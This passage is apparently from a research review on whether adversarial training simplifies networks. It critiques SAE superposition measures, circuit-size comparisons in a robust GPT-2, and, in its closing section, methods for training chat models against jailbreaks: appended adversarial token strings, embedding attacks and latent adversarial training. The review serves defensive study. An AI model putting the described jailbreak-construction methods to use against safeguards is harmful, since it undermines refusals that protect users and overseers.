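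It is also not entirely clear which networks Gorton and Lewis used. They describe them as ResNet-18s but give the widths of the four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are the widths of a ResNet-50. A ResNet-18 has 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Either the architecture or the widths must be wrong, so the dictionary for the last stage, with eight entries per unit, could have had 4,096 entries or 16,384. The comparison between robust and standard models should still hold, since the mistake presumably applies to all of them, but the results are harder to compare with other work on ResNet-18.

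### Attacked images activate more features

If attacks exploit overlap between features, attacked images should activate many features that the original images don't. Gorton and Lewis tested this by counting the active SAE features on 100,000 images per condition.

| Layer | Clean images | Single-step attack | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
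| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

These counts must come from their ReLU SAEs, because a TopK SAE with $k$ of at most 32 can't have 126 active entries. In the last row, PGD nearly tripled the number of active features, while the single-step attack barely changed it. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a multi-step attack is better at exploiting interference that builds up through the network.

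The increase fits their theory, but there is another reason to expect it. An SAE learns which directions tend to occur together in its training data. If an attack produces an unusual activation vector, the SAE may need many entries to approximate it, whether or not the attack worked through overlapping features. If the last stage has 512 channels, 351 active entries is more than two thirds of the number of dimensions, so the code is hardly sparse. Images with heavy noise or strange colours would be a useful comparison, because they are also unusual but are not optimised to exploit interference.

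It would also help to know how the increase depends on robustness. Gorton and Lewis don't state which of their models these counts come from. Their theory predicts that PGD with the same budget will activate fewer extra features in a robust model than in a standard one, and they already have the models to test this.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues wanted a measure of superposition for networks whose true features nobody knows. They train an SAE on a layer, add up each dictionary entry's activation over many inputs, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives entry $i$ a share $p_i$ of the layer's activation. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

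$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

If a layer has four features with equal shares, $F$ is 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and $F$ is about 2.6. Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity, where a forest dominated by one species counts as less diverse than a forest with the same species in equal numbers. Bereska and colleagues measure superposition by dividing $F$ by the number of units in the layer, and they say the layer has superposition when the result is above 1.

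The example shows why $F$ is hard to read as a number of features. It can rise from 2.6 to 4 when three weak features become as active as the strong one, even if the network learns nothing new. If the layer has two units, its measured superposition rises from 1.3 to 2.

$F$ also doesn't depend on the features' directions. It is calculated only from activation shares, so four equally active features get a score of 4 whether their directions are at right angles or nearly identical. If $F$ were a true count of the features and exceeded the number of units, some of them would have to overlap. But features can also overlap when the score is below the number of units, and the score can change when the overlap doesn't.

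Bereska and colleagues tested $F$ on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five units. The values of $F$ computed from SAE activations had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values computed from the models' own weights. However, the researchers trained these models without adversarial training, so the test doesn't show that $F$ still follows the overlap when adversarial training changes it.

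The value of $F$ also depends on the SAE's settings. In a test on networks with 64 hidden units, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using $F$ only to compare networks analysed with identical settings.

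### Adversarial training can raise or lower the count

If vulnerability comes from superposition, adversarial training should reduce $F$ everywhere. Bereska and colleagues tested this on fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of small clothing images, and on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes, the network width and the strength of the training attack.

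| Setting | Effective features compared with ordinary training |
| --- | --- |
| Two classes | Up to 2 times as many |
| Three classes | More after moderate adversarial training, fewer after strong adversarial training |
| Ten classes (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST) | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to 4 times as many |

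The effect of adversarial training also depended on network width. On MNIST, single-hidden-layer networks with only 8 units lost effective features on every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Narrowing the whole ResNet-18 to a quarter of its usual width eliminated the increase in effective features in the late layers and made the decrease in the early layers smaller.

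Bereska and colleagues explain this with two regimes. When a network has capacity to spare ("abundance"), it becomes robust by adding features that help it resist attacks. When the task is hard relative to the network's capacity ("scarcity"), it does so by dropping features, as the superposition account predicts. So a large network that only has to separate two digits has room for extra features, but a small one that has to tell ten kinds of clothing apart does not.

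I find this plausible, but nobody has a way to calculate how demanding a task is relative to a network's capacity, so we can't predict which regime a new network will be in. The ResNet-18 also lost features in early layers and gained them in late layers, so one network can be in different regimes at different layers. Bereska and colleagues suggest that early layers process low-level patterns that are easy to exploit with small perturbations, while late layers can safely add features, but they haven't tested this explanation.

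They also list several results they can't explain. One is the rise and fall with three classes. Another is that in some fully connected networks, the two-class task had fewer effective features than the three-class task, contrary to the general trend. Fully connected networks also lost the most features in their first layer, and convolutional networks in their second. The gap between feature counts on clean and attacked images ranged from negligible to large, with no obvious pattern.

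That last gap affects their main statistics. They summarised each experiment by the slope of one line fitted to the counts from clean and attacked images together. An attack can activate extra features by itself, as in the last stage of Gorton and Lewis's network, so the slope reflects both the network's adversarial training and the attack on the image. Understanding a robust model's ordinary behaviour requires the slope for clean images alone.

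#### How strong were the CIFAR-10 attacks?

The strength of the adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is unclear because Bereska and colleagues give the budgets in their experiments as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 without naming the norm. It is probably $L_\infty$, since on MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01, the standard setting for an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3.

But on CIFAR-10 they used ten steps of 2/255. Starting from the original image, that attack can change a pixel value by at most 20/255, or about 0.08, so it can't use all of a 0.1 budget, let alone 0.3.

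The results also point to smaller budgets. For the ResNet-18 at twice its usual width, the slope is nearly 80, meaning that raising the budget by 1 would add about 80 times the original count. The fitted trend across widths gives a slope of about 58 at the usual width. At that slope, a budget of 0.3 would raise the average count to about 18 times its original value, yet the largest growth in any layer was fourfold. A budget of 8/255, the usual choice for CIFAR-10, would raise the average to about 2.8 times its original value. The real budgets were therefore probably around 8/255, although this is an inference from the reported figures.

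### Why do the two studies disagree?

The two papers' results may be compatible. Suppose a robust layer has four equally active features at right angles to each other, while a standard layer represents the same four features in only two dimensions, with 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of the total activity. An SAE will reconstruct the robust layer more accurately, as Gorton and Lewis found. The robust layer will also have more effective features ($F$ = 4 compared with 2.6), as Bereska and colleagues found in late layers. In this example, adversarial training has removed the superposition even though $F$ went up.

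The scale of the activations could also make the measures disagree. Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with a fixed penalty of 0.1 on the size of the code. If dictionary directions have length 1 and don't overlap, the best code for a feature of strength $a$ minimises $(a - z)^2 + 0.1z$, which gives $z = a - 0.05$. The penalty therefore reduces every active feature by the same amount, which is a larger share of the weak ones. With one feature of strength 1 and three of strength 0.06, $F$ is about 1.2. If every activation becomes three times as large, $F$ rises to about 1.6, even though only the features' scale has changed.

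Gorton and Lewis standardised their activations to avoid problems like this, because they had noticed that models trained with different budgets had slightly different activation statistics. Bereska and colleagues don't list this step among their settings. If adversarial training increases the scale of activations in late layers, some of the fourfold growth could be an artefact. I don't know whether it does, but it would be easy to check.

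The tasks also differ. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet-18 has much less spare capacity on ImageNet. If the two-regime idea is right, the ImageNet models should be closer to scarcity and should lose features, which fits the lower reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis also used models trained with $L_2$ attack budgets, while Bereska and colleagues probably used $L_\infty$ budgets.

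The answer also depends on the layer. The two studies' results are consistent in early layers, with lower error in one and fewer effective features in the other, and seem to conflict mostly in late layers. Late layers also count more in the overall slopes for the ResNet-18, because Bereska and colleagues weighted each layer by its number of parameters, and most of a ResNet-18's parameters are in its late layers.

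#### An experiment that would decide

I'd start with the toy models, where the true overlap is known. Gorton and Lewis already have standard and robust toy networks at many levels of sparsity, so it would take very little work to train SAEs on them and calculate reconstruction error and $F$. The results would show which measure, if either, follows the real change in superposition after adversarial training.

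The next step would be to train standard and robust ResNet-18 models on subsets of ImageNet with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, keeping the image size and attack the same. Researchers would then standardise the activations, apply both measures to every layer, and report results for clean and attacked images separately. If the two regimes are real, $F$ on clean images should rise with ten classes and fall with 1,000. If the error falls in both cases, lower error can't be a sign that the network has fewer features.

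Bereska and colleagues propose training a joint SAE on a standard and a robust model together, which could show what the extra features are. Because the SAE would describe both models with the same dictionary, researchers could see whether the robust model keeps the standard model's features and adds variants of them, or replaces them with different ones. This matters more for interpretability than the number of features, since a network with twice as many could be easier to understand if the new ones correspond to things people recognise.

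### How far can SAE measures be trusted?

All of this assumes that an SAE's dictionary reflects the network, but the dictionary also depends on the SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only those weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and only 30% on the larger Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the others.

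If an SAE finds a feature in a robust model that another SAE didn't find in the standard model, this is weak evidence that the models differ, because two SAEs trained on the same model might differ as much. Any comparison of dictionaries needs this same-model baseline, especially for TopK SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose found to be less consistent than ReLU SAEs even at the same sparsity.

Totals such as reconstruction error are probably safer. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared. The unstable features, which almost never reappeared, had little effect on the reconstruction. Switching off four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage. As a group, the unstable features also covered roughly the same part of the activation space in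 every SAE, even though the SAEs divided it up differently. $F$ should be fairly robust to this instability, because unstable features are rarely active and so have small shares. These results are all from language models, though, and I'd want to see them repeated on image classifiers.

A low reconstruction error also doesn't mean that an SAE's features have stabilized. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from the language model Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the same model. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was almost as good, but only 2% of the features in a BatchTopK SAE, a variant of TopK, closely matched those of the reference SAE. After 50 million, 29% did. Bereska and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from 10,000 test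 images. A fully connected layer provides only one activation vector per image, while a convolutional layer provides many, so the features found in fully connected layers may be far from stable.

Part of the error depends on how well the SAE itself was trained. In many SAEs, some entries are dead, meaning that they never activate. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that about 20% of entries were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 entries. Fixing the dot product of each entry's encoder and decoder directions at 1 nearly eliminated dead entries and improved the reconstruction, without changing the network being studied. So if more entries happen to die when the SAE is trained on a standard model, that model will look more complicated than it is. Researchers can rule this out by reporting dead entries for each model, as Elimadi did for GPT-2, where there were almost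 none.

#### Are the features meaningful?

Even a stable dictionary with low error can mislead someone who looks only at decoder directions to learn what its features do. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes features whose decoder directions look correct but whose encoders behave quite differently. This can happen in ordinary SAE training, without any attack.

Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can still produce features with plausible automatic explanations, a result Gerasimov and colleagues cite. An untrained network has learned nothing about language, so the plausibility must come from the input text and the method of explanation. For image models, this suggests comparing an untrained network with the standard and robust ones. If its features look about as sensible as the robust model's, then sensible-looking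 features are weak evidence about the effects of adversarial training.

### Has anyone rated the features of robust models?

Neither study tested whether people can understand the features. Bereska and colleagues note that their results make it harder to explain why robust models seem more interpretable. If these models were more interpretable simply because they represent less, $F$ should have fallen everywhere. They suggest that adversarial training might replace shortcuts people can't see with richer features they can see, or that interpretability might improve only under scarcity. Choosing between these explanations would require people to rate the features.

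A suitable score already exists. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other. They scale the feature's activation on each image $n$ to a value $\tilde a_n$ between 0 and 1, and use a separate image model, DINOv2, to calculate the similarity $s_{nm}$ of each pair of images. The score is the average similarity, weighted by how strongly both images activate the feature:

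$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give any feature that is active on few images a score near 0, which doesn't fit the paper's description of the score or its reported values of up to 1.)

Suppose the images are two parrots and a ruler. The parrots have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler. A feature with activations of 1 and 0.8 on the parrots and 0.1 on the ruler scores 0.75. If its activation on the ruler is 0.9 instead, it scores 0.36.

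The score agrees reasonably well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the top images for two features and asked which set's images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but rose to 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. So the score is good enough to compare large groups of features, but not to rank two features with similar scores.

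As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published this score, or any similar rating of SAE features, for adversarially trained image models. Pach and colleagues used the score on CLIP and SigLIP, which are trained on images and captions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a related measure, semantic consistency, on SAE features from a ResNet-18, but that network wasn't adversarially trained either. The gap is strange because the robust models, the SAE methods and the scores are all available, and scoring the robust models' features would test the original claim much more directly than measuring reconstruction error does.

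Anyone comparing SAEs trained on robust and standard models will have to match them carefully. Pach and colleagues found that allowing fewer active entries made features more monosemantic but the reconstruction worse. The SAE explained 31% of the variance in the activations with one active entry per image and 75% with 50. If robust models' activations are easier to reconstruct, the models can be compared at the same number of active entries (L0) or at the same error, but usually not both. I'd report both comparisons, since a robust model that reaches the same error with fewer active features might score higher on monosemanticity only for that reason.

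The choice of image model could also bias the result. DINOv2 tends to rate two images as similar if they show the same kind of object, but Chen and colleagues found that robust networks have more units that detect colours and textures and fewer that detect objects. A feature that responds to stripes might get a low score because zebras, shirts and fences are different objects, even though a person would immediately see what they have in common. A study could therefore test the features with people as well, ideally using the prediction tasks from the human studies of single units, so that a texture detector scores well if people can predict its responses.

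## Does a robustly trained language model have smaller circuits?

A network can have cleaner features without its computations being easier to follow, so testing whether adversarial training simplifies those computations requires comparing circuits. Elimadi seems to be the only researcher to have compared circuits in matched robust and standard models, in the GPT-2 study mentioned earlier for its lower SAE error. The robust model's circuit was much smaller than the standard model's when it had to reproduce nearly all of a behaviour, but no smaller when it had to reproduce only 85%.

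### Indirect object identification

The main behaviour in the study is indirect object identification (IOI), which interpretability researchers already know well. Given "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed a key to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters, performs it. They scored the model by its logit difference, the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

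The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads detect that "Tom" appears twice. Others use this to steer the "name mover" heads away from the repeated name, and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output.

When the researchers knocked out the name movers, other heads that normally do little took over their function. This is called self-repair, and it makes circuits hard to identify, because a head can look unimportant when tested alone and still matter once other heads are knocked out.

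### Training matched models

Elimadi trained seven copies of the public GPT-2 Small checkpoint on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, one with ordinary training and six with adversarial training. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, so the attacks changed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Each attack took ten PGD steps. Depending on the model, the $L_2$ budget per token was 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the average embedding length, and the loss on attacked text made up 20% or 50% of the total loss.

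Elimadi first tried training from scratch, but after 9.9 billion tokens a standard model got only 55.4% of IOI prompts right, so it had hardly learned the behaviour. A variant trained against single-step attacks had a loss of 1.20 under that attack and 24.70 under the ten-step attack, much like the overfitting that Mądry and colleagues saw in image models. Elimadi therefore started from a checkpoint that could already do the task, and used multi-step attacks for both training and testing. The robust models inherited their IOI circuit from ordinary training, so the experiment shows how adversarial training changes an existing circuit. A network trained adversarially from the start might learn a different one.

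The adversarial models had to get at least 85% of 1,000 IOI prompts right, and their loss under the ten-step attack had to be within 0.10 of their loss under a single-step attack. The second requirement guards against models that resist weak attacks only because their gradients are misleading. Four models met both requirements, and Elimadi picked the one whose loss rose least under attack, by 0.362, compared with 1.642 for the standard model. Its IOI accuracy was 99.4%, against 99.6% for the standard model.

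### Fewer active features

Elimadi trained the SAEs on the activations entering block 8 of each model. On the IOI prompts, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant positions in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard one. Elimadi also estimated each feature's effect on the logit difference. In the robust model, 276 features accounted for 90% of the total effect, compared with 343 in the standard one.

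The robust model uses fewer features for the task than the standard model, 276 compared with 343, because it has fewer active features overall. Those 276 are a slightly larger share of its active features, at 23% compared with 21% for the standard model.

Across all seven models, the number of active features fell steadily as robustness increased. Reconstruction error was lower in all six adversarially trained models than in the standard one, but among those six it didn't consistently fall with robustness. Both measures depend on SAEs and so have the problems described earlier, whereas the circuit results don't depend on SAEs.

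### How to find a circuit and measure its faithfulness

In this study a circuit is a set of edges, each of which carries the output of one component to the input of another. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges between its attention heads, its other processing layers (MLPs), its input and its output. Testing them one by one would require a separate run of the model for each edge. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

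$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z'_u$ is its output on a corrupted prompt, and $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. Suppose corrupting the prompt moves $u$'s output by 2 in a direction where the loss rises by 0.3 per unit. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is then 0.6.

This estimate can miss an important edge if the loss is flat at the original prompt but steep nearby. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original embeddings. Elimadi used their version, EAP-IG, with five points and 200 prompts, and kept the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

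The faithfulness test then corrupts every edge outside the circuit. If $Y$ is the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{corrupt})}{Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupt})}$$

Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, which reverses the right answer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), the same kind of swap changed GPT-2's score from 3.55 to −3.55. If the clean score is 4, the corrupted score is −4 and the circuit scores 3.2, then the circuit's faithfulness is (3.2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 90%.

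On this scale, a circuit with no preference between the names gets 50%, and a circuit needs a score of only 2.8, or 70% of the clean score, to reach 85%. Hanna and colleagues instead corrupted their prompts by replacing the repeated name with a third one, which leaves the original two names about equally likely. The corrupted score is then about 0, so a circuit that scores 3.2 is only 80% faithful. Faithfulness percentages from different studies are therefore often not comparable.

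### Circuit sizes

Elimadi tested 16 circuit sizes, roughly doubling each time, and recorded the first one to reach each level of faithfulness.

| Faithfulness | Standard model | Robust model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 512 edges (1.6% of the graph) | 1,000 edges (3.1%) |
| 80% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 85% | 1,000 (3.1%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 90% | 4,000 (12.3%) | 1,000 (3.1%) |
| 95% | 16,000 (49.2%) | 2,000 (6.2%) |

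Because the sizes are so far apart, two models that tie could still differ in circuit size by almost a factor of two. At 95%, the standard model needs about half of its edges, which hardly counts as a circuit.

Even the robust model's 1,000 edges are a lot for a person to read. Wang and colleagues needed a whole paper to explain 26 heads. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, or at most 650. Elimadi also didn't try to interpret any of the edges.

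All six adversarial models showed the advantage at high faithfulness, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. Elimadi also trained one standard and one robust model on a different collection of web text, FineWeb. The robust model again needed fewer edges at 90% (1,000 against 4,000) and at 95% (2,000 against 8,000). It also needed fewer at 70% (512 against 1,000), the reverse of the main result, so the standard model's lead at low faithfulness doesn't look reliable.

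The seven robust models share just two standard controls, which weakens this replication. If the first control happened to have an unusually large circuit, the circuits of all six robust models compared with it would look small. The original GPT-2 checkpoint would make a useful third control and needs no further training.

#### The curves behind the thresholds

The difference looks smaller in the faithfulness values themselves.

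| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 73% | 87% | 89% | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| Robust | 61% | 91% | 97% | 92% | 98% | 99% |

At every size shown from 1,000 edges up, short of the whole graph, the robust model's circuit is more faithful than the standard model's, but only by one to eight points. The standard model's faithfulness changes little between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a gap of a few points can make a large difference to the number of edges needed to reach 90%. For example, the standard model falls just short of 90% at 2,000 edges, so its circuit is counted as needing 4,000.

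The robust model's curve also falls, from 97% at 2,000 edges to 92% at 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and its advantage would shrink from eightfold to twofold. Drops like this are a known problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a measure of *un*faithfulness rose from 0.267 with 31 edges to around 80 in larger circuits.

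So recovering almost all of the robust model's behaviour seems easier, but "eight times fewer edges" overstates how much easier.

### Is the robust model's computation really simpler?

An alternative explanation is that the robust model's computation is simpler only because the model does less, which also leaves it less sure of its answers. Suppose 1,000 edges produce a logit difference of 3 in both models, and thousands of minor edges add another 1 in the standard model. The standard model's clean score is then 4, and its 1,000-edge circuit is 87.5% faithful. If adversarial training removes the minor contributions, the robust model's clean score is 3 and the same circuit is 100% faithful.

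Matching the models on accuracy doesn't rule this out, since a model can prefer the right name 99% of the time with either score. Elimadi reports the IOI accuracies but not the clean logit differences, which would be easy to add.

The study's second task makes this explanation more plausible. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads that an event lasted from, say, 1741 to "17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score, which is the probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, was 0.671 in the standard model and 0.442 in the robust one. Across the six adversarial models, the score tended to fall as robustness rose. Adversarial training can therefore weaken a behaviour without destroying it. Because of this drop, Elimadi doesn't use Greater-Than as a test of circuit size. Both models reached 85% with 128 edges and 90% with 256, and only at 95% did the robust model need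 fewer edges (2,000 against 8,000).

#### Could the method work better on robust models?

EAP-IG might also be better at finding circuits in robust models than in standard ones. On the original GPT-2 Small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG circuits for IOI levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits chosen by testing each edge quickly passed 0.8. So at least some of the low faithfulness on IOI comes from the gradient estimate rather than the model. The flat stretch in Elimadi's curve for the standard model could have the same cause.

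Adversarial training on embeddings could make the estimate more accurate by making the loss change more smoothly with the embeddings. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's results on image models suggest that the loss does change more smoothly in robust networks. But the training attacks were fairly small, and replacing one name with another may change the embeddings much more, so the loss might not be as smooth over that distance. Testing each edge directly in both models would settle the question. This would be slow, but Hanna and colleagues have already done it for a model of this size.

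How edges are selected also matters, because taking the highest-scoring ones can produce a circuit with disconnected pieces. As a check on EAP-IG, Elimadi built circuits with a method that keeps them connected, which raised the area under the IOI faithfulness curve by 0.81. With the simpler method, the area was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, a difference of 0.27. Elimadi doesn't give the sizes at which the connected circuits reach 90% and 95% faithfulness, so it isn't clear that the robust model would keep its advantage.

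Self-repair is harder to rule out. The faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit at once, so backup heads outside it can't restore the behaviour. But backups can still distort the scores used to choose the circuit's edges. Elimadi looked for backup components by removing likely substitutes together. The resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and were far below 85% faithful in both models, so this check provides little evidence about the results at 90% and 95%.

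### Would another set of prompts give the same circuit?

Elimadi found each circuit once, from a single set of 200 prompts. Other work suggests that this isn't enough to establish a modest difference in size. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly resampled the prompts for three tasks, including IOI, and ran EAP-IG on each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

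The size of a circuit also depends on the settings of the method used to find it. Méloux and colleagues applied different variants of the method to the Greater-Than task in the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and got circuits of 10, 16, 17 and 23 edges, all with an error rate of 0.20. Elimadi rightly used the same settings for every model, but the robust model's advantage might be larger or smaller with other settings.

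However, circuits aren't arbitrary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied eight analytic choices, such as the metric and the kind of corruption, on one model and one task. At a given size, the circuits differed less from one another than random ones would, with an instability of 0.27 compared with 0.42 for random circuits.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove the unstable parts. They delete a random selection of the prompts, run a circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge goes into the final circuit only if it appears in nearly all the runs. With a high enough level of agreement, they can prove that the choice of edges won't change if someone adds, removes or replaces a limited number of prompts. (The proof holds with 99.9% confidence, because it relies on random samples.)

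On GPT-2 Small, their certified IOI circuit was as accurate as the ordinary EAP-IG circuit and had 58% fewer edges, 12.9% of the graph instead of 30%. The model was the same, so the difference in size came from the method alone. Applying certification to Elimadi's models would show whether the standard model's extra edges are a stable part of its computation. If most of them depend on which prompts are used, certification should remove them, and much of the gap in circuit size would disappear.

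Circuit size may also vary between models because of randomness in training, which makes comparisons less certain. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that passes a 95% threshold on IOI. Five models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds needed two or three heads each, and OpenAI's GPT-2 Small needed at most four. These counts are far smaller than Elimadi's because they come from a different test and count heads instead of edges. Elimadi's models all start from one checkpoint, which should reduce the variation from randomness, but nobody has measured how much remains.

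An average over prompts can also hide failures on particular ones. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* that the published IOI circuit behaves quite differently from the full model on some ordinary IOI prompts. A circuit that is 95% faithful on average might still be wrong about the cases an auditor cares about. Adversarial training aims to improve a model's worst-case behavior, so it would be useful to know whether robust models' circuits are also more faithful on their worst prompts.

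### Where adversarial inputs act in a circuit

Earlier studies used circuits to examine adversarial inputs without training any model to be robust. The clearest example is *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024), a study of how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms, such as adding "O" after "Chief Executive Officer (CE". The researchers found three attention heads that matter most for the third letter, then searched for third words that make the model get that letter wrong and collected 1,000 examples.

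Words starting with A were about six times as common among these examples as in the original data, and words starting with S about three times as common. Most of the error came from one of the three heads, which tended to output "Q" when the right letter was A or S. So at least some vulnerabilities are concentrated in a component that researchers can find. García-Carrasco and colleagues don't explain why the head produces this error. An obvious next step is to check whether the letters' directions overlap. Adversarial training on this task would show whether the same head is corrected or other heads take over its role.

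Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, used EAP-IG to find circuits in a multilingual model that classifies reviews as positive or negative. They concluded that circuits with components for processing Polish word endings resist attacks better than circuits without them. Their evidence is weak, because all their circuits with 75 or more edges scored between 44% and 60% even on ordinary text, and guessing would score about 50%.

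Only the 50-edge circuits worked reasonably well. The circuit with the word-ending components scored 89% on ordinary text and 88% under an attack called BERT-Attack, while the comparison circuit scored 70% and 67%. The gap between them was 19 points on ordinary text and 21 under attack, so the attack added little to it. Larger circuits can also be unreliable, since going from 50 edges to 75 cut the word-ending circuit's score on ordinary text from 89% to 45%.

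### Robust image models

Nobody seems to have compared circuit sizes in robust and standard image models, although most of the evidence about robustness and interpretability comes from image models. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds robust circuits in an image model, meaning circuits that provably keep matching the full model when the input changes slightly. In one traffic-sign example, such a circuit had 26 channels, while one found by ordinary sampling had 35 and was not robust. Both circuits come from the same model, so the difference in size is not evidence about the effect of adversarial training.

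The evidence from image models could support either outcome. Chalasani and colleagues found more concentrated explanations in robust models, which might suggest smaller circuits. But if Chen and colleagues are right that robust networks need more units because each one is simpler, the circuits should be larger.

The tools for a comparison exist. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) recovers edge circuits in vision transformers, and circuits found from different samples of the same class share 60% to 80% of their edges by Méloux and colleagues' measure. Anani and colleagues have applied their method to the standard ResNet-50, and robust versions of that network have been public for years.

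Such a study would need a better measure of success than accuracy on one class. In Anani and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, certified circuits in a ResNet-101 identified their own class 95% of the time, compared with 78% for the full network. A circuit can beat the full network by dropping the channels that recognise competing classes. A robust model starts with lower accuracy, so its circuits could look good just because they have more room to improve. Measuring how closely each circuit matches the full model's scores for all classes would avoid this problem.

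## What changes inside chat models trained against jailbreaks?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer anyway. Several groups have adapted adversarial training to make refusals more reliable, and a few have examined the internals of the resulting models. This work has mostly covered how the models represent refusal, so it provides much less evidence about whether the rest of the network becomes easier to understand.

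### Attacking words, embeddings or activations

Tokens can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so the most direct approach is to train on real attack prompts. A method called R2D2 does this with strings of tokens that an automated search appends to harmful requests. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens, so each search has to run the model a great many times.

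Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the token embeddings instead. They used ten gradient steps to find a change to each token's embedding, at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length, that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to make a safe answer more likely under the attack and the harmful one less likely. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text, but the models also became more robust to attacks made of real tokens. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2.

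Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further into the network. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the attack and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

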